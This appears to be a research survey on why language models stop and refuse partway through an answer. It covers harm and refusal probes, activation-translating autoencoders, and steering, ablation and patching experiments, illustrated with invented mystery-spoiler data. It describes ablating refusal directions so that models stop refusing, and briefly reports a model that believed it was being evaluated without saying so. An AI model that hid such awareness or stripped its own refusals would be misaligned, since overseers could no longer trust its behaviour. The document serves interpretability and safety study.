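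Mismatch could still matter when sampling picks an unlikely word. Suppose the library's model was about to say that the watch gives the captain an alibi, but the program happens to pick a word that leads towards the doctor. The model might stop because the text now differs from what it was likely to write. With saved probabilities, researchers can calculate S − H for the last few words before each refusal and compare it with S − H at the same position in responses to the same prompt that continued. If S − H tends to be higher before refusals, mismatch is a possible cause. But an unlikely word also changes the content, so the researchers should check whether a different model reading the same text also becomes more likely to stop there.

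Researchers can then compare stop rates across labels and authors. The table gives invented rates for three models. Each model reads the same set of unfinished answers under different labels, as well as another model's versions of those answers.

| Unfinished answer | Model F | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own words, labelled as its own | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Same words, labelled as a visitor's | 58% | 25% | 57% |
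| Another model's version, labelled as its own | 61% | 59% | 30% |

Model F stops about equally often in all three cases, so content reading is enough to explain its refusals, though the model could also have privileged access.

Model G stops much less often when the label names a visitor. It may apply its rule mainly to its own speech. This would be sensible, because the ending can't be spoiled for a visitor who already knows it. Applying the rule this way requires the model to read the label but not to monitor its states. Self-specific monitoring could also produce this pattern if the model tracks where an answer is heading only when it takes the answer to be its own.

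Model H responds to authorship even when the label stays the same. Researchers should have another model reword H's answers without changing their meaning before concluding that H compares the text with its own plans. If H's stop rate also drops to about 30% on the reworded answers, it is probably responding to a familiar style.

For models that reason before answering, researchers can also replay the unfinished answer without the reasoning. A drop in the stop rate would show that the refusal depended on something in the reasoning that wasn't in the answer. It wouldn't establish privileged access, because anyone who read the reasoning would have the same information.

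Lindsey's method comes closest to a direct test, because it changes the model's states without changing any words. Researchers would take unfinished sentences that could lead to either the culprit or an alibi, and add a vector for one of those endings at an earlier point in the answer. They would then remove the vector and measure the probability of a refusal at the end of the unfinished sentence. As controls, they would add vectors for unrelated concepts, add the same vectors only after the sentence, and ask the model factual questions about the plot to check that the vectors hadn't changed its representation of the story.

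If the vector for the culprit made refusal more likely and the controls didn't, the model would be using information that no reader of the text has. That would support the weaker form of self-specific monitoring but not the stronger one, because a direct link from "doctor" to an apology would produce the same result. A null result would be harder to interpret, since the vector may not match the state the model normally uses.

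## Reading harm representations while the response is being written

Stop rates show how a model treats an unfinished answer, but researchers have to infer what happened inside the model. With an open model, they can read the hidden states to check whether the model represented its answer as harmful before it stopped, and how long before. Several groups have read harm from hidden states, in both prompts and responses, but apparently nobody has followed the signal token by token up to a mid-generation refusal, so the procedure for doing that is a proposal.

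### Two ways to read a property

To build a probe for the library's model, researchers would save hidden states from a few thousand unfinished answers and label each one 1 if the text gives away the ending and 0 if it doesn't. They would then fit one weight for every number in the hidden state. If h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probe computes

s = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

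The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. A score s of zero gives a probability p of 0.5, and higher scores bring p closer to 1. Training adjusts w and b so that, on average, −log p is small for the spoilers and −log(1 − p) is small for the harmless answers. This method is called logistic regression.

A difference-of-means direction needs no fitting. Researchers average the hidden states of the spoilers, subtract the average for the harmless answers, and scale the result to length 1 to get a direction v. They read this direction in a new hidden state h by computing v · h. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used this method to find a direction for refusal, and several later studies build on it.

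The two methods can disagree. The table shows six invented answers from a model whose hidden states have only two numbers.

| Answer | Hidden state | Score along the mean difference | Probe score s | Probe probability p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiler 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Spoiler 2 | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Spoiler 3 | (5, 4) | 5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Harmless 1 | (−1, 0) | −1 | −2 | 0.12 |
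| Harmless 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Harmless 3 | (3, 4) | 3 | −2 | 0.12 |

Here the two numbers rise and fall together for a reason unrelated to spoilers, such as answer length. The mean difference is (3, 2) − (1, 2) = (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling. This direction uses only the first number, so the last harmless answer scores higher than the first spoiler. The probe, with weights of 2 and −2 and b = 0, cancels the shared variation and separates the two groups perfectly.

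Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, similarly found that the two methods gave refusal directions 63° apart in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and that only the probe's direction separated individual examples. But a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so it should be judged only by its accuracy on new material. Kazei reduced each hidden state to 16 numbers before fitting the probe, which makes memorising harder.

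### Why harm and refusal need separate probes

If researchers train one probe on harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered, they can't tell whether the probe detects harm or refusal. They therefore can't use it to tell whether the model refused because of the content or because of surface cues.

To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They checked whether the hidden states for these requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests or accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's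 turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction to the hidden states made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone couldn't show that the directions differed. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harm direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In Llama 2, they found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions, which means the directions were almost at right angles.

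This is good evidence that the harm direction affects how the model judges a request. It is less clear what the refusal direction represents. In the comments on the team's blog post, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question about harm isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that they had named the direction for its function, and that it mostly makes the model write words with a negative or refusing sense. A "refusal probe" may therefore be detecting upcoming words rather than a decision to decline.

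They also found that harm directions can vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. A harm probe trained on one category could therefore miss harm in another. If the model refused in the missed category, it would seem not to have recognized the harm, and researchers might wrongly attribute the refusal to a surface cue. Researchers should test the harm probe on each kind of content in the study before interpreting a low score.

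Zhao and colleagues read these signals in prompts, whereas Chua, Wu and colleagues looked for them in responses (*HARC*, 2026). Chua and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of each response and built a harm direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones. For the refusal direction, they compared refusals with harmful answers to the same prompts, so the prompt's subject couldn't explain the difference.

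In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions lay along a single axis at layer 12 but were nearly at right angles at layer 27. Separate probes for harm and refusal would therefore measure much the same thing at layer 12, so researchers should choose a layer where the directions differ. The model's activations also represented harm in its own answer when they had not represented it in the prompt. This signal is a possible cause of mid-generation refusals that was absent at the start. However, it was averaged over 32 tokens, so the result can't show when it appeared.

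### Lining up responses on the stop

A study of timing needs a score at every token. Researchers would first train the two probes on responses that are not part of the study, and settle on a layer. They would then proceed as follows:

1. Run each mid-generation refusal through the model and record the harm score, the refusal score and the model's probability of starting a refusal at every token.
2. Number the tokens backwards from the stop, so that the first token of the refusal is 0 and the one before it is −1.
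3. Find responses to the same prompt that were still answering at that position, and record their scores at the same tokens.
4. Subtract the scores of the responses that continued from those of the responses that stopped, and average over all the matched sets.

If T is the position of the stop and k counts tokens relative to it, the result is

D(k) = average of [s_stopped(T + k) − s_continued(T + k)]

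Matching on position is necessary because scores can drift over a response for reasons unrelated to harm. The matched responses must also differ in wording before the stop, since identical text would always make D zero.

The table gives invented average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the library's model.

| | 20 tokens before | 10 before | 5 before | 1 before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score, stopped | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
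| Harm score, continued | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Refusal score, stopped | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Refusal score, continued | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The harm scores separate between 10 and 5 tokens before the stop, while the refusal scores separate only in the last few tokens. The model seems to have detected the spoiler before it moved towards refusing.

Averages can also create a pattern that no single response has. If the harm score jumps abruptly in every response, but 5 tokens before the stop in some and 15 or 25 in others, the average will look like a slow build-up. Such delays are likely, because the late refusal traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku came only when a new sentence began. Researchers should also align the responses on the first word that reveals the ending, and look at individual curves as well as averages.

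In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of alignment to 40 pairs of prompts, lining up each pair on the one key word that differed, such as "cake" in the harmless version. They copied hidden states from the harmful prompt into the run on the harmless one and recorded where this made the model refuse. The effect was strongest in the middle layers at the tokens just after the key word. It then weakened, and recovered only partly at the end of the prompt. If responses behave similarly, a probe that reads only the last token before a stop will miss the signal at its strongest.

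### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Harm score | Refusal score and probability |
|---|---|---|
| External cut-off | May be high, if the outside filter reacted to harm | No rise at the point where the text ends |
| Prompt-triggered refusal | No reliable difference between responses that stop and those that continue | Already raised at the end of the prompt, or rises at a usual place whatever the text contains |
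| Surface-cue refusal | Doesn't need to rise | Rises just after the cue, including in harmless text |
| Content reading | Rises once the text gives enough information, then the refusal signal follows | Rises after the harm score, possibly at the next sentence |
| Self-specific monitoring | Can rise before any reader of the text could tell | Follows the model's own leaning, even when the text is equally open |

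A flat harm score before the model stops is only weak evidence that a surface cue triggered the stop, unless the researchers have shown that the probe works on similar text. A high score at the end of the prompt is also ambiguous, because the model may represent the subject as risky without yet being set to refuse.

An early rise is also weaker evidence of self-monitoring than it seems, because predicting the next word often requires anticipating where a sentence is going. Another model reading "The stopped watch on the table proves that the" may anticipate the doctor's guilt just as early. Researchers should therefore train a second harm probe on the hidden states of a near-twin that reads the same text. If both probes rise six tokens before the stop, reading is enough to explain the signal. If only the model's own probe rises that early, and it does so on many sentences that are equally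 open under the near-twin's predictions, the model has information that the near-twin lacks, though this would still not amount to second-order representation.

### Where in the response to read

The choice of token can change the result completely. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) compared reading harm from the last token the model had generated with reading it from a turn header inserted partway through the response. A turn header is the short run of tokens that normally marks the start of the assistant's reply.

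They took readings every 25 tokens from responses of up to 500 tokens, and trained a logistic regression on about 600,000 of them. At the inserted header, it separated harmful from harmless text with over 99.5% accuracy on held-out examples, in models from several developers. Classification from the last generated token was consistently less accurate. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama-3.1-8B's states, the harmful and harmless groups became more mixed at that token as the response went on, while at the header they moved further apart. Such a plot can hide a separation that exists in the full space, but the probes' higher accuracy at the header is consistent with this one.

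The header is the same every time, so any differences the probe detects there must come from the earlier text, which reaches the header's tokens through attention. The reading was often clearest at the word for the assistant's role. A line break inserted in the same place was far less effective.

Part of the probe's accuracy may come from recognising writing style, because one model wrote all the harmful training texts and the harmless ones came from two public collections. Two other results make it unlikely that style explains the whole effect. The probe also caught harmful responses that the tested models had written themselves. On harmless questions chosen for their alarming words, it wrongly flagged only 0.4% of Gemma 2 9B's responses, although the model by itself refused 14.0% of those questions.

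Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already knows its text is harmful and that the header lets it act on this knowledge. But the header also places the model at the start of a new reply with the harmful text in view, which is exactly where ordinary safety training teaches refusal. The header could therefore prompt an assessment that the model wasn't making before, much as asking "was that rude?" makes someone think about a remark they hadn't considered.

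The researchers' analysis of Gemma 2 fits this second reading, at least for refusal. They tracked seven internal features linked to refusal through a harmful text, and found that the features stayed near zero along the text and jumped at the inserted header. However, they tested only one example, and the tool for finding the features came from a version of the model without chat training. The features also track refusal, which can stay low even when a model represents a text as harmful.

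Chua and colleagues provide better evidence for a standing assessment, because they could read harm from ordinary response tokens without inserting anything. The two findings may not conflict. The state at any one token contains a lot of information about the next word, which changes from token to token, and averaging over 32 tokens cancels much of that variation. The harm signal may also be strong at some tokens, such as the ends of sentences, and weak at most others.

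Researchers could separate the two possibilities by pausing each response at the same points, copying it, and inserting the header only in the copy while the original continues undisturbed. If readings from the original's own tokens predict which responses will stop, the model has some signal related to stopping even without the header. If only the header readings predict this, the text contains enough for an assessment, but there is no evidence that the model made one before the researchers intervened. The readings from the original are more relevant because an ordinary mid-generation refusal happens without an inserted header.

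As a control, researchers could also train probes at the header for unimportant properties, such as whether the plot so far includes a ship. If those properties were as easy to read as harm, the header would probably hold a general summary of the text, and finding harm represented there wouldn't show that the model tracks harm in particular.

### What else a probe can pick up

Probes often pick up the topic instead of the property they are meant to detect. If most of the spoilers in the training set come from murder mysteries and most of the harmless answers from romances, a probe can score well by detecting mysteries. Kazei studied unanswerable questions, where small models either refuse or make something up, and addressed this problem by comparing each probe with classifiers given only the question's words, its length and similar features, its subject and its expected difficulty.

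The probe beat the best of these classifiers at predicting whether the model would refuse or invent an answer, by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B, the gain of 2.2 points was within the normal variation between test runs. Using the hidden states improved predictions of whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly by at most 3 points. A probe's accuracy can therefore look impressive even when a classifier could achieve most of it from the prompt alone. In a refusal study, the comparison classifier should see the prompt and the answer so far.

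Kazei also chose the best of 29 layers for each probe, which gives the probe a small advantage even when the hidden states contain no extra information. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of responses and testing the probe on another.

A probe can also detect the refusal's opening words before the model writes them. At the last token before a stop, the hidden state has to produce the first word of the refusal, so almost any refusal probe will respond. Such a signal may not mean that the model will go on to refuse. When Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states along the refusal direction, every response began with a refusal opening, but only about a third ended up as refusals, and the rest went on to answer. The rate was the same when Kazei wrote the opening for the model and left its hidden states alone. In that model, the direction seems to control how a response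 begins more than whether the model declines. Gemma 2 2B completed 87% of its refusals after a strong push, but only 30% to 40% after a weaker one.

These refusals came at the start of a response and were due to lack of knowledge, not harm, so the proportions may differ for refusals that come later. Still, a signal that appears only at the last token before "I'm sorry" shouldn't count as evidence that the model judged what it had written. Researchers should train the harm probe on text that contains no refusals and look for a signal several tokens before the refusal. They could also train the model to stop with an arbitrary symbol instead of an apology. A probe that detects harm should then give the same readings as before, while one that had learned to detect an apology should fail.

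Hidden states can also contain information that the model doesn't use. An accurate linear probe shows that the hidden states separate two groups, but its training doesn't depend on what the model does with that difference. Chua and colleagues found responses in which both the harm and refusal signals were strong but the model kept answering. They suggest that the signals came too late to change the course of the response. The harm score could likewise rise before a refusal without contributing to it, so researchers have to change the signal to find out whether it contributes.

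### When the model judges its own response

Asking a model about its response is easier than reading its hidden states, but the two methods can give very different answers. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, compared them using a security model with about 4 billion parameters. Of the model's 600 responses to a mix of aggressive security requests and harmless ones, 282 were refusals. A small trained readout, which scores the possible answers from the model's hidden states without generating text, identified refusals with 96.5% accuracy. When asked to judge in words whether each response was a refusal, the model was 76.5% accurate and missed 48.9% of the refusals.

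Judging by the totals, the model's main problem seems to have been a high threshold for calling its responses refusals. About 138 of its errors were misses, which leaves about three false alarms among the 318 responses that weren't refusals. That gives a sensitivity (d') of roughly 2.4 and a criterion (c) of about 1.2. The readout, with a miss rate of 4.6% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, had a d' of about 3.6 and a c near 0.1. The readout was more sensitive, but a lower threshold would have reduced the model's misses considerably. The model may, for instance, have counted partial refusals as answers.

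The readout's success doesn't show that the hidden states held private information. Both methods judged completed responses, in which the refusal was visible in the text. The readout was almost as accurate, at 94.8%, on responses from the base model, which hadn't had the security training. A much larger model that only read the original responses got 94.5% right. Like the inserted header, the readout also works at special tokens that serve as a question, so it may prompt an assessment that the model wouldn't otherwise make.

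The study does show that self-reports are a poor test of whether a model has represented something internally. If the library's model stops before naming the culprit and then denies that anything was wrong, its hidden states may still have represented the spoiler clearly. A correct explanation is no better evidence, because the model can infer it from the text afterwards. Researchers who want both probe scores and self-reports should record the scores first, then ask for the self-report in a copy of the conversation so that the question can't affect the response they are measuring.

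### Translating hidden states into text

A probe detects only the property its designers chose. Newer tools produce words, so they can suggest a cause that researchers hadn't considered. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of models that start as copies of the model under study. A verbalizer turns a hidden state into a short description, and a reconstructor tries to recover the hidden state from the description alone. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) expresses the goal of their joint training as

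maximise cos(R(V(h)), h)

where V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and cos the cosine similarity. Unrelated hidden states may already be quite similar, so the paper also rescales the result:

r = (cos − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average similarity between a reconstruction and the wrong hidden states. For example, if the similarity were 0.9 and the floor were 0.6, r would be 0.75.

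Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used these descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and checked such findings with independent methods. For refusals, researchers could translate the hidden states at each of the last 20 tokens before the model stops. A description such as "the summary is about to identify the doctor" would suggest a specific signal to test.

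The training rewards descriptions that allow reconstruction but does not require them to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify a hidden state and still be wrong about what that state does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well descriptions separate true claims from false ones. In 40 conversations, a scoring model compared the true description of a hidden state with eight descriptions of other states, and the true one scored higher in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent alternatives in which one, two or four claims had been falsified, it scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

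That weakness matters for refusals because the explanations can differ by a single claim. A description may reliably match a state to a particular sentence about a stopped watch but be wrong about whether the model was leaning towards the doctor or the captain's alibi.

The methods are improving quickly. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, train the verbalizer on the whole range of hidden states that would fit a description, which curbs the growth of invented claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims and combined information from several layers and tokens, which would suit a study of timing, but they found that long training can make descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks after early gains. The Jacobian lens is a lighter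 alternative that uses one linear map per layer to list concepts the model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results from an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

Developers have practical reasons to pursue such tools. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating hidden states, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

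For mid-generation refusals, researchers should treat a verbalizer's description of a hidden state as a hypothesis and train a probe to test it on new responses. They should be especially careful with descriptions that suggest a second-order representation, such as "the model realises it is about to break the rule". The verbalizer is itself a language model and may have added "realises" because it tends to write that way. The hidden state may contain only the doctor's guilt and a rising chance of an apology.

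## Intervening on the model to test what causes the stop

If the harm score rises just before the library's model stops, that signal may have caused the stop or may only have risen alongside the real cause. Researchers can test this by changing the signal while the model writes and seeing whether the stops change too. Neuroscientists silence brain regions for the same reason, but changes to a language model can be much more precise, and researchers can rerun the same unfinished answer with and without them. Nobody appears to have done this for mid-generation refusals, so the tests on the library's model are proposals, and the published results come from refusals of whole requests or from other tasks.

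### Adding, removing and swapping a signal

Suppose a probe has given researchers a direction v, of length 1, that seems to mean "this answer is about to give away the ending". Steering adds a multiple of v to a hidden state h, with α setting the strength:

h′ = h + αv

Ablation removes whatever part of h lies along v:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

Suppose a model's hidden states have only two numbers, with h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The reading v · h is then 2. Steering with α = 3 adds 3v to h, which gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the reading to 5. Ablation subtracts 2v from h, which gives (0.8, −0.6) and lowers the reading to 0. Steering tests whether more of the signal is enough to make the model stop, while ablation tests whether the model needs the signal to stop. Since zero may itself be an unusual reading, researchers often set the signal to its average value in ordinary answers instead.

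Patching copies values from one run of the model into another. Suppose researchers write two versions of *The Winter Ferry*, one in which the doctor is guilty and one in which the cook is. They give the model the same unfinished answer with each: "Only the doctor had no need to wonder how the passenger died". That answer gives away the ending only if the doctor did it. The researchers copy hidden states from the doctor version into the cook version, one token and layer at a time. If copying the states at "wonder" makes the model stop, those states carry information that the stop depends on.

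Patching copies values from a real run, so it is less likely than strong steering to put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Hu and colleagues validated their patching setup by copying hidden states from before the point where two texts differ. Those states are identical, so copying them should change nothing.

### Controls for an intervention

Any large enough push can disrupt a model, so researchers repeat the experiment with pushes of the same size in random directions. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates a model's hidden states within a plane. With a randomly chosen plane, five of six models hardly changed, but Qwen2.5-3B changed erratically. A single random direction is therefore a weak control, and researchers should try many.

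This control has overturned some apparent results. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that adding a harm direction to Llama-3.1-8B seemed to flip 23% of its judgements, but flipped none in a rerun with pushes of matched size and a random control. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, text inserted into the model's reasoning moved its hidden states along the refusal direction, but they moved just as far along about one in five random directions that matched the states' natural spread. Matching the spread matters because hidden states vary far more along some directions than others.

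Researchers should also choose the intervention's direction, layer and strength using one set of prompts and test them on another. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, validated its refusal directions on separate requests before using them. It also generated new unmodified responses under the same settings as the modified ones, so that a change in settings couldn't be mistaken for an effect of the intervention.

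An intervention that makes the model write gibberish will also keep it from revealing the murderer, so researchers need to check that the model still writes fluently. The usual measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise per token on ordinary text, and lower is better. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, compared several ways of making Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and Indian languages, refuse harmful requests that it had previously answered. Halving the output of one late attention layer made it refuse 54% of them and multiplied perplexity by only 1.09. Tripling the output of another late component multiplied perplexity by 23.7 and produced no clean refusals. Perplexity can miss the loss of a particular skill, so researchers should also ask the library's model factual questions about the plot.

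Researchers should also score whole responses, because a model may begin to refuse and then carry on. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian et al. (2026) studied a model further trained on harmful material. For 68 requests, its initial probability of refusing was between 0.6 and 0.9, yet 52 of its responses went on to include harmful content.

### What a separate monitor would look like

Researchers would look for a separate monitor by removing one candidate component at a time from the library's model and measuring four things. The table gives invented results. The model would score 50% just by guessing whether a visitor's text contains a spoiler.

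| | Stops before a spoiler | Stops on safe answers | Recognises spoilers when asked | Refuses "who did it?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 60% | 5% | 92% | 99% |
| Random direction removed | 59% | 5% | 92% | 99% |
| Component P removed | 8% | 4% | 91% | 98% |
| Component Q removed | 1% | 0% | 91% | 2% |
| Component R removed | 12% | 5% | 57% | 64% |

Removing P eliminates nearly all of the model's well-placed stops, but the model still recognises spoilers and refuses direct requests. This pattern would favour a separate monitor. Removing R also prevents most stops, but probably because the model can no longer recognise spoilers.

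Removing Q abolishes refusals of every kind. The model may still detect each spoiler but have no way to act on it, so the result shows only that the researchers removed the means of refusing. Published ablations of refusal directions often look like this. When Reblitz-Richardson removed one from OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score on moral judgements changed by only two percentage points. When Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B away from refusing questions it couldn't answer, the model mostly made up answers instead, but it still correctly answered the questions it had got right before.

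Researchers can test whether the model still detects spoilers without Q by giving it another way to respond, such as the arbitrary opt-out symbol. If it can no longer refuse in words but still prints the symbol before spoilers, the monitor is still working.

A simpler explanation for the pattern for P is that the intervention slightly weakened every refusal. Suppose it lowers the log-odds of refusing, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 2 everywhere. A stop rate of 60% then falls to 17%, but a refusal rate of 99% falls only to 93%. The late stops would seem to depend on a special component only because they were less certain to begin with. Researchers should therefore include direct requests that the model refuses about 60% of the time. If those refusals also fall to 17%, P is not specific to late stops.

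The case for a separate monitor would be stronger if removing some other component eliminated refusals of direct requests but did not affect the late stops. Even then, P might merely be responding to the text in the model's own turn, so researchers would still need to vary how the text is labeled and who wrote it.

### From one refusal direction to many

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reported that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on one direction in their hidden states. Erasing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

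A later study by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), however, found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of requests too vague to answer and of requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. When the researchers removed the direction for unsafe requests, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in several of the other categories.

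Adding any of the 11 directions affected how often a model refused about equally, though the style of the refusals differed. With strong steering, Gemma 2 9B refused at least 92% of the requests it should decline and at least 93% of harmless ones. In the opt-out test's terms, steering lowered the model's criterion and left almost no sensitivity. A direction that makes a model refuse almost everything is a poor candidate for the component that decides when to stop.

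Models can also have backup features that take over when others are suppressed. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B that become active only when researchers suppress earlier ones. So even if removing a candidate monitor barely changes the stop rate, that monitor may still have caused the original stops. This may be why McKenzie and colleagues saw only a small drop in restarts when they switched off the features they had linked to restarting. Researchers should check which inactive features become active after an ablation. They can also patch the candidate's values from a run that stopped into one that continued, because backups can't hide an effect that the researchers add.

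Interventions are also harder to interpret in reasoning models. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled several lines of reasoning for each prompt and several answers for each line of reasoning. In all four models tested, answers to the same prompt were more consistent in whether they refused when they also followed the same reasoning, so the decision to refuse can form while the model reasons. Removing a refusal direction worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. If this intervention reduced late stops, the reason might be that the model had become worse at following its own argument.

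### What information a refusal uses

Patching can also show which of a model's representations affect its refusals. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B with 42 pairs of similar requests (23 original pairs and 19 from a replication). In one pair, the first request was for help embezzling an employer's money and the second was for help managing it honestly. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson copied internal values from one request to the other at the end of the prompt, then measured how far the hidden state moved along two directions, one for refusing and one for judging something morally wrong.

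The next step was to copy only the part of those values that lay along k directions carrying moral content:

R(k) = movement when swapping k directions / movement when swapping everything

If R(k) is 0.5, those k directions account for half of the effect.

| Directions swapped (k) | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on moral judgement, R(k) | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Effect on refusal, R(k) | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

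Swapping more moral content kept increasing the effect on the judgement signal, but the effect on the refusal signal levelled off after three directions. Swapping a single harm direction moved the refusal signal by 0.33 of the full amount, about as much as swapping the moral directions together. Random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow harm signal and not on most of the moral content the model represents.

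The levelling-off appeared in both sets of pairs, but the difference between refusal and judgement is less certain, because one measure of it was 0.21 with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The harm direction also explains only about a third of the effect on refusal. The experiment measured movement inside the model rather than actual refusals, and in a separate test OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of even the most serious requests.

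The finding doesn't hold for every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral content accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, compared with 0.59 for the harm direction alone. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions hardly changed it. Refusal and judgement therefore seem to share more internal processing in Llama than in OLMo-3. The result for Qwen2.5-7B fell in between and was inconclusive.

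The Llama tests also show how an intervention can come too late. Replacing harmful content with harmless content consistently moved the refusal signal when done at earlier layers, but not at the layer where Reblitz-Richardson read the signal. By that layer, whether Llama would refuse had apparently already been determined. Researchers who find that a patch has no effect on late stops should repeat it at earlier layers and tokens.

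All these measurements come from the end of the prompt. If refusals partway through an answer also depend on a narrow signal, the library's model could represent that a sentence breaks its rule and still finish the sentence. Researchers could test this by repeating the swap on unfinished answers, using a direction for "this is a spoiler" instead of the one for moral content.

### A harm signal that has to persist

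Kompella and Mahajan's results relate more directly to what happens while a model writes. They built a harm direction for Sarvam-30B by comparing its hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts. They added it at a middle layer and estimated from each later layer how likely a refusal word was. At the layer where they added the direction, the log-probability of a refusal word rose by 1.7. The gain faded over the next few layers, and at the output the log-probability was 1.3 lower than without the added direction.

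When Kompella and Mahajan added the same direction again at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% interval: 50% to 78%). It also refused 4% of harmless requests. Random directions of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. They conclude that the model builds a refusal over the course of generation rather than in a single pass through its layers.

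This doesn't show that the model monitors its output, because the researchers supplied the signal themselves and the model didn't have to detect anything in its own answer. They also built the direction from prompts. A refusal triggered by the prompt could work the same way, with information retained from the harmful request making refusal slightly more likely at every token.

A weak, constant signal toward refusal can produce many refusals without any monitoring. Suppose, for illustration, that the signal gives the model a 5% chance of starting a refusal at each new sentence. Over 20 sentences, the chance of a refusal is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The refusals would start at scattered points in the answer, and some would look as though the model had just noticed a problem.

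The comparison between adding the direction once and adding it repeatedly is also uneven, because the first test followed a single prediction through the layers while the second scored whole responses. A fairer comparison would add the direction at one token, let the model continue normally and score the complete response. Kompella and Mahajan didn't measure how the repeated steering affected fluency, and they tested it in only one model. Because that model reasons before it answers, some of the refusals may have formed during its reasoning.

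Because the rate on harmless requests was low, the added direction must combine with something the model already represents. A signal that simply forced refusals would have affected both kinds of request. The existing representation could be an assessment of the text, or the model may just have been closer to refusing the harmful requests from the start.

Researchers could add the spoiler direction to the library's model for only ten tokens, at different points in the same unfinished answers. If the model stops soon after each pulse on risky answers but not on safe ones, a brief signal is enough, and its timing matters. If it stops only when researchers keep adding the direction for the rest of the answer, the constant-pressure account fits better. They could also let the natural signal rise and ablate it five tokens later. If the model still stopped, the information would already have reached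 some other state.

### Detecting interference as a possible second-order representation

The best-studied candidate for a monitor inside a language model detects "thoughts" that researchers inject into the model's hidden states, and is unrelated to harm. Lindsey found that Claude could sometimes report such a thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later traced how Gemma 3 27B does this, using 500 concepts such as bread and justice. The model never reported an injection when there was none.

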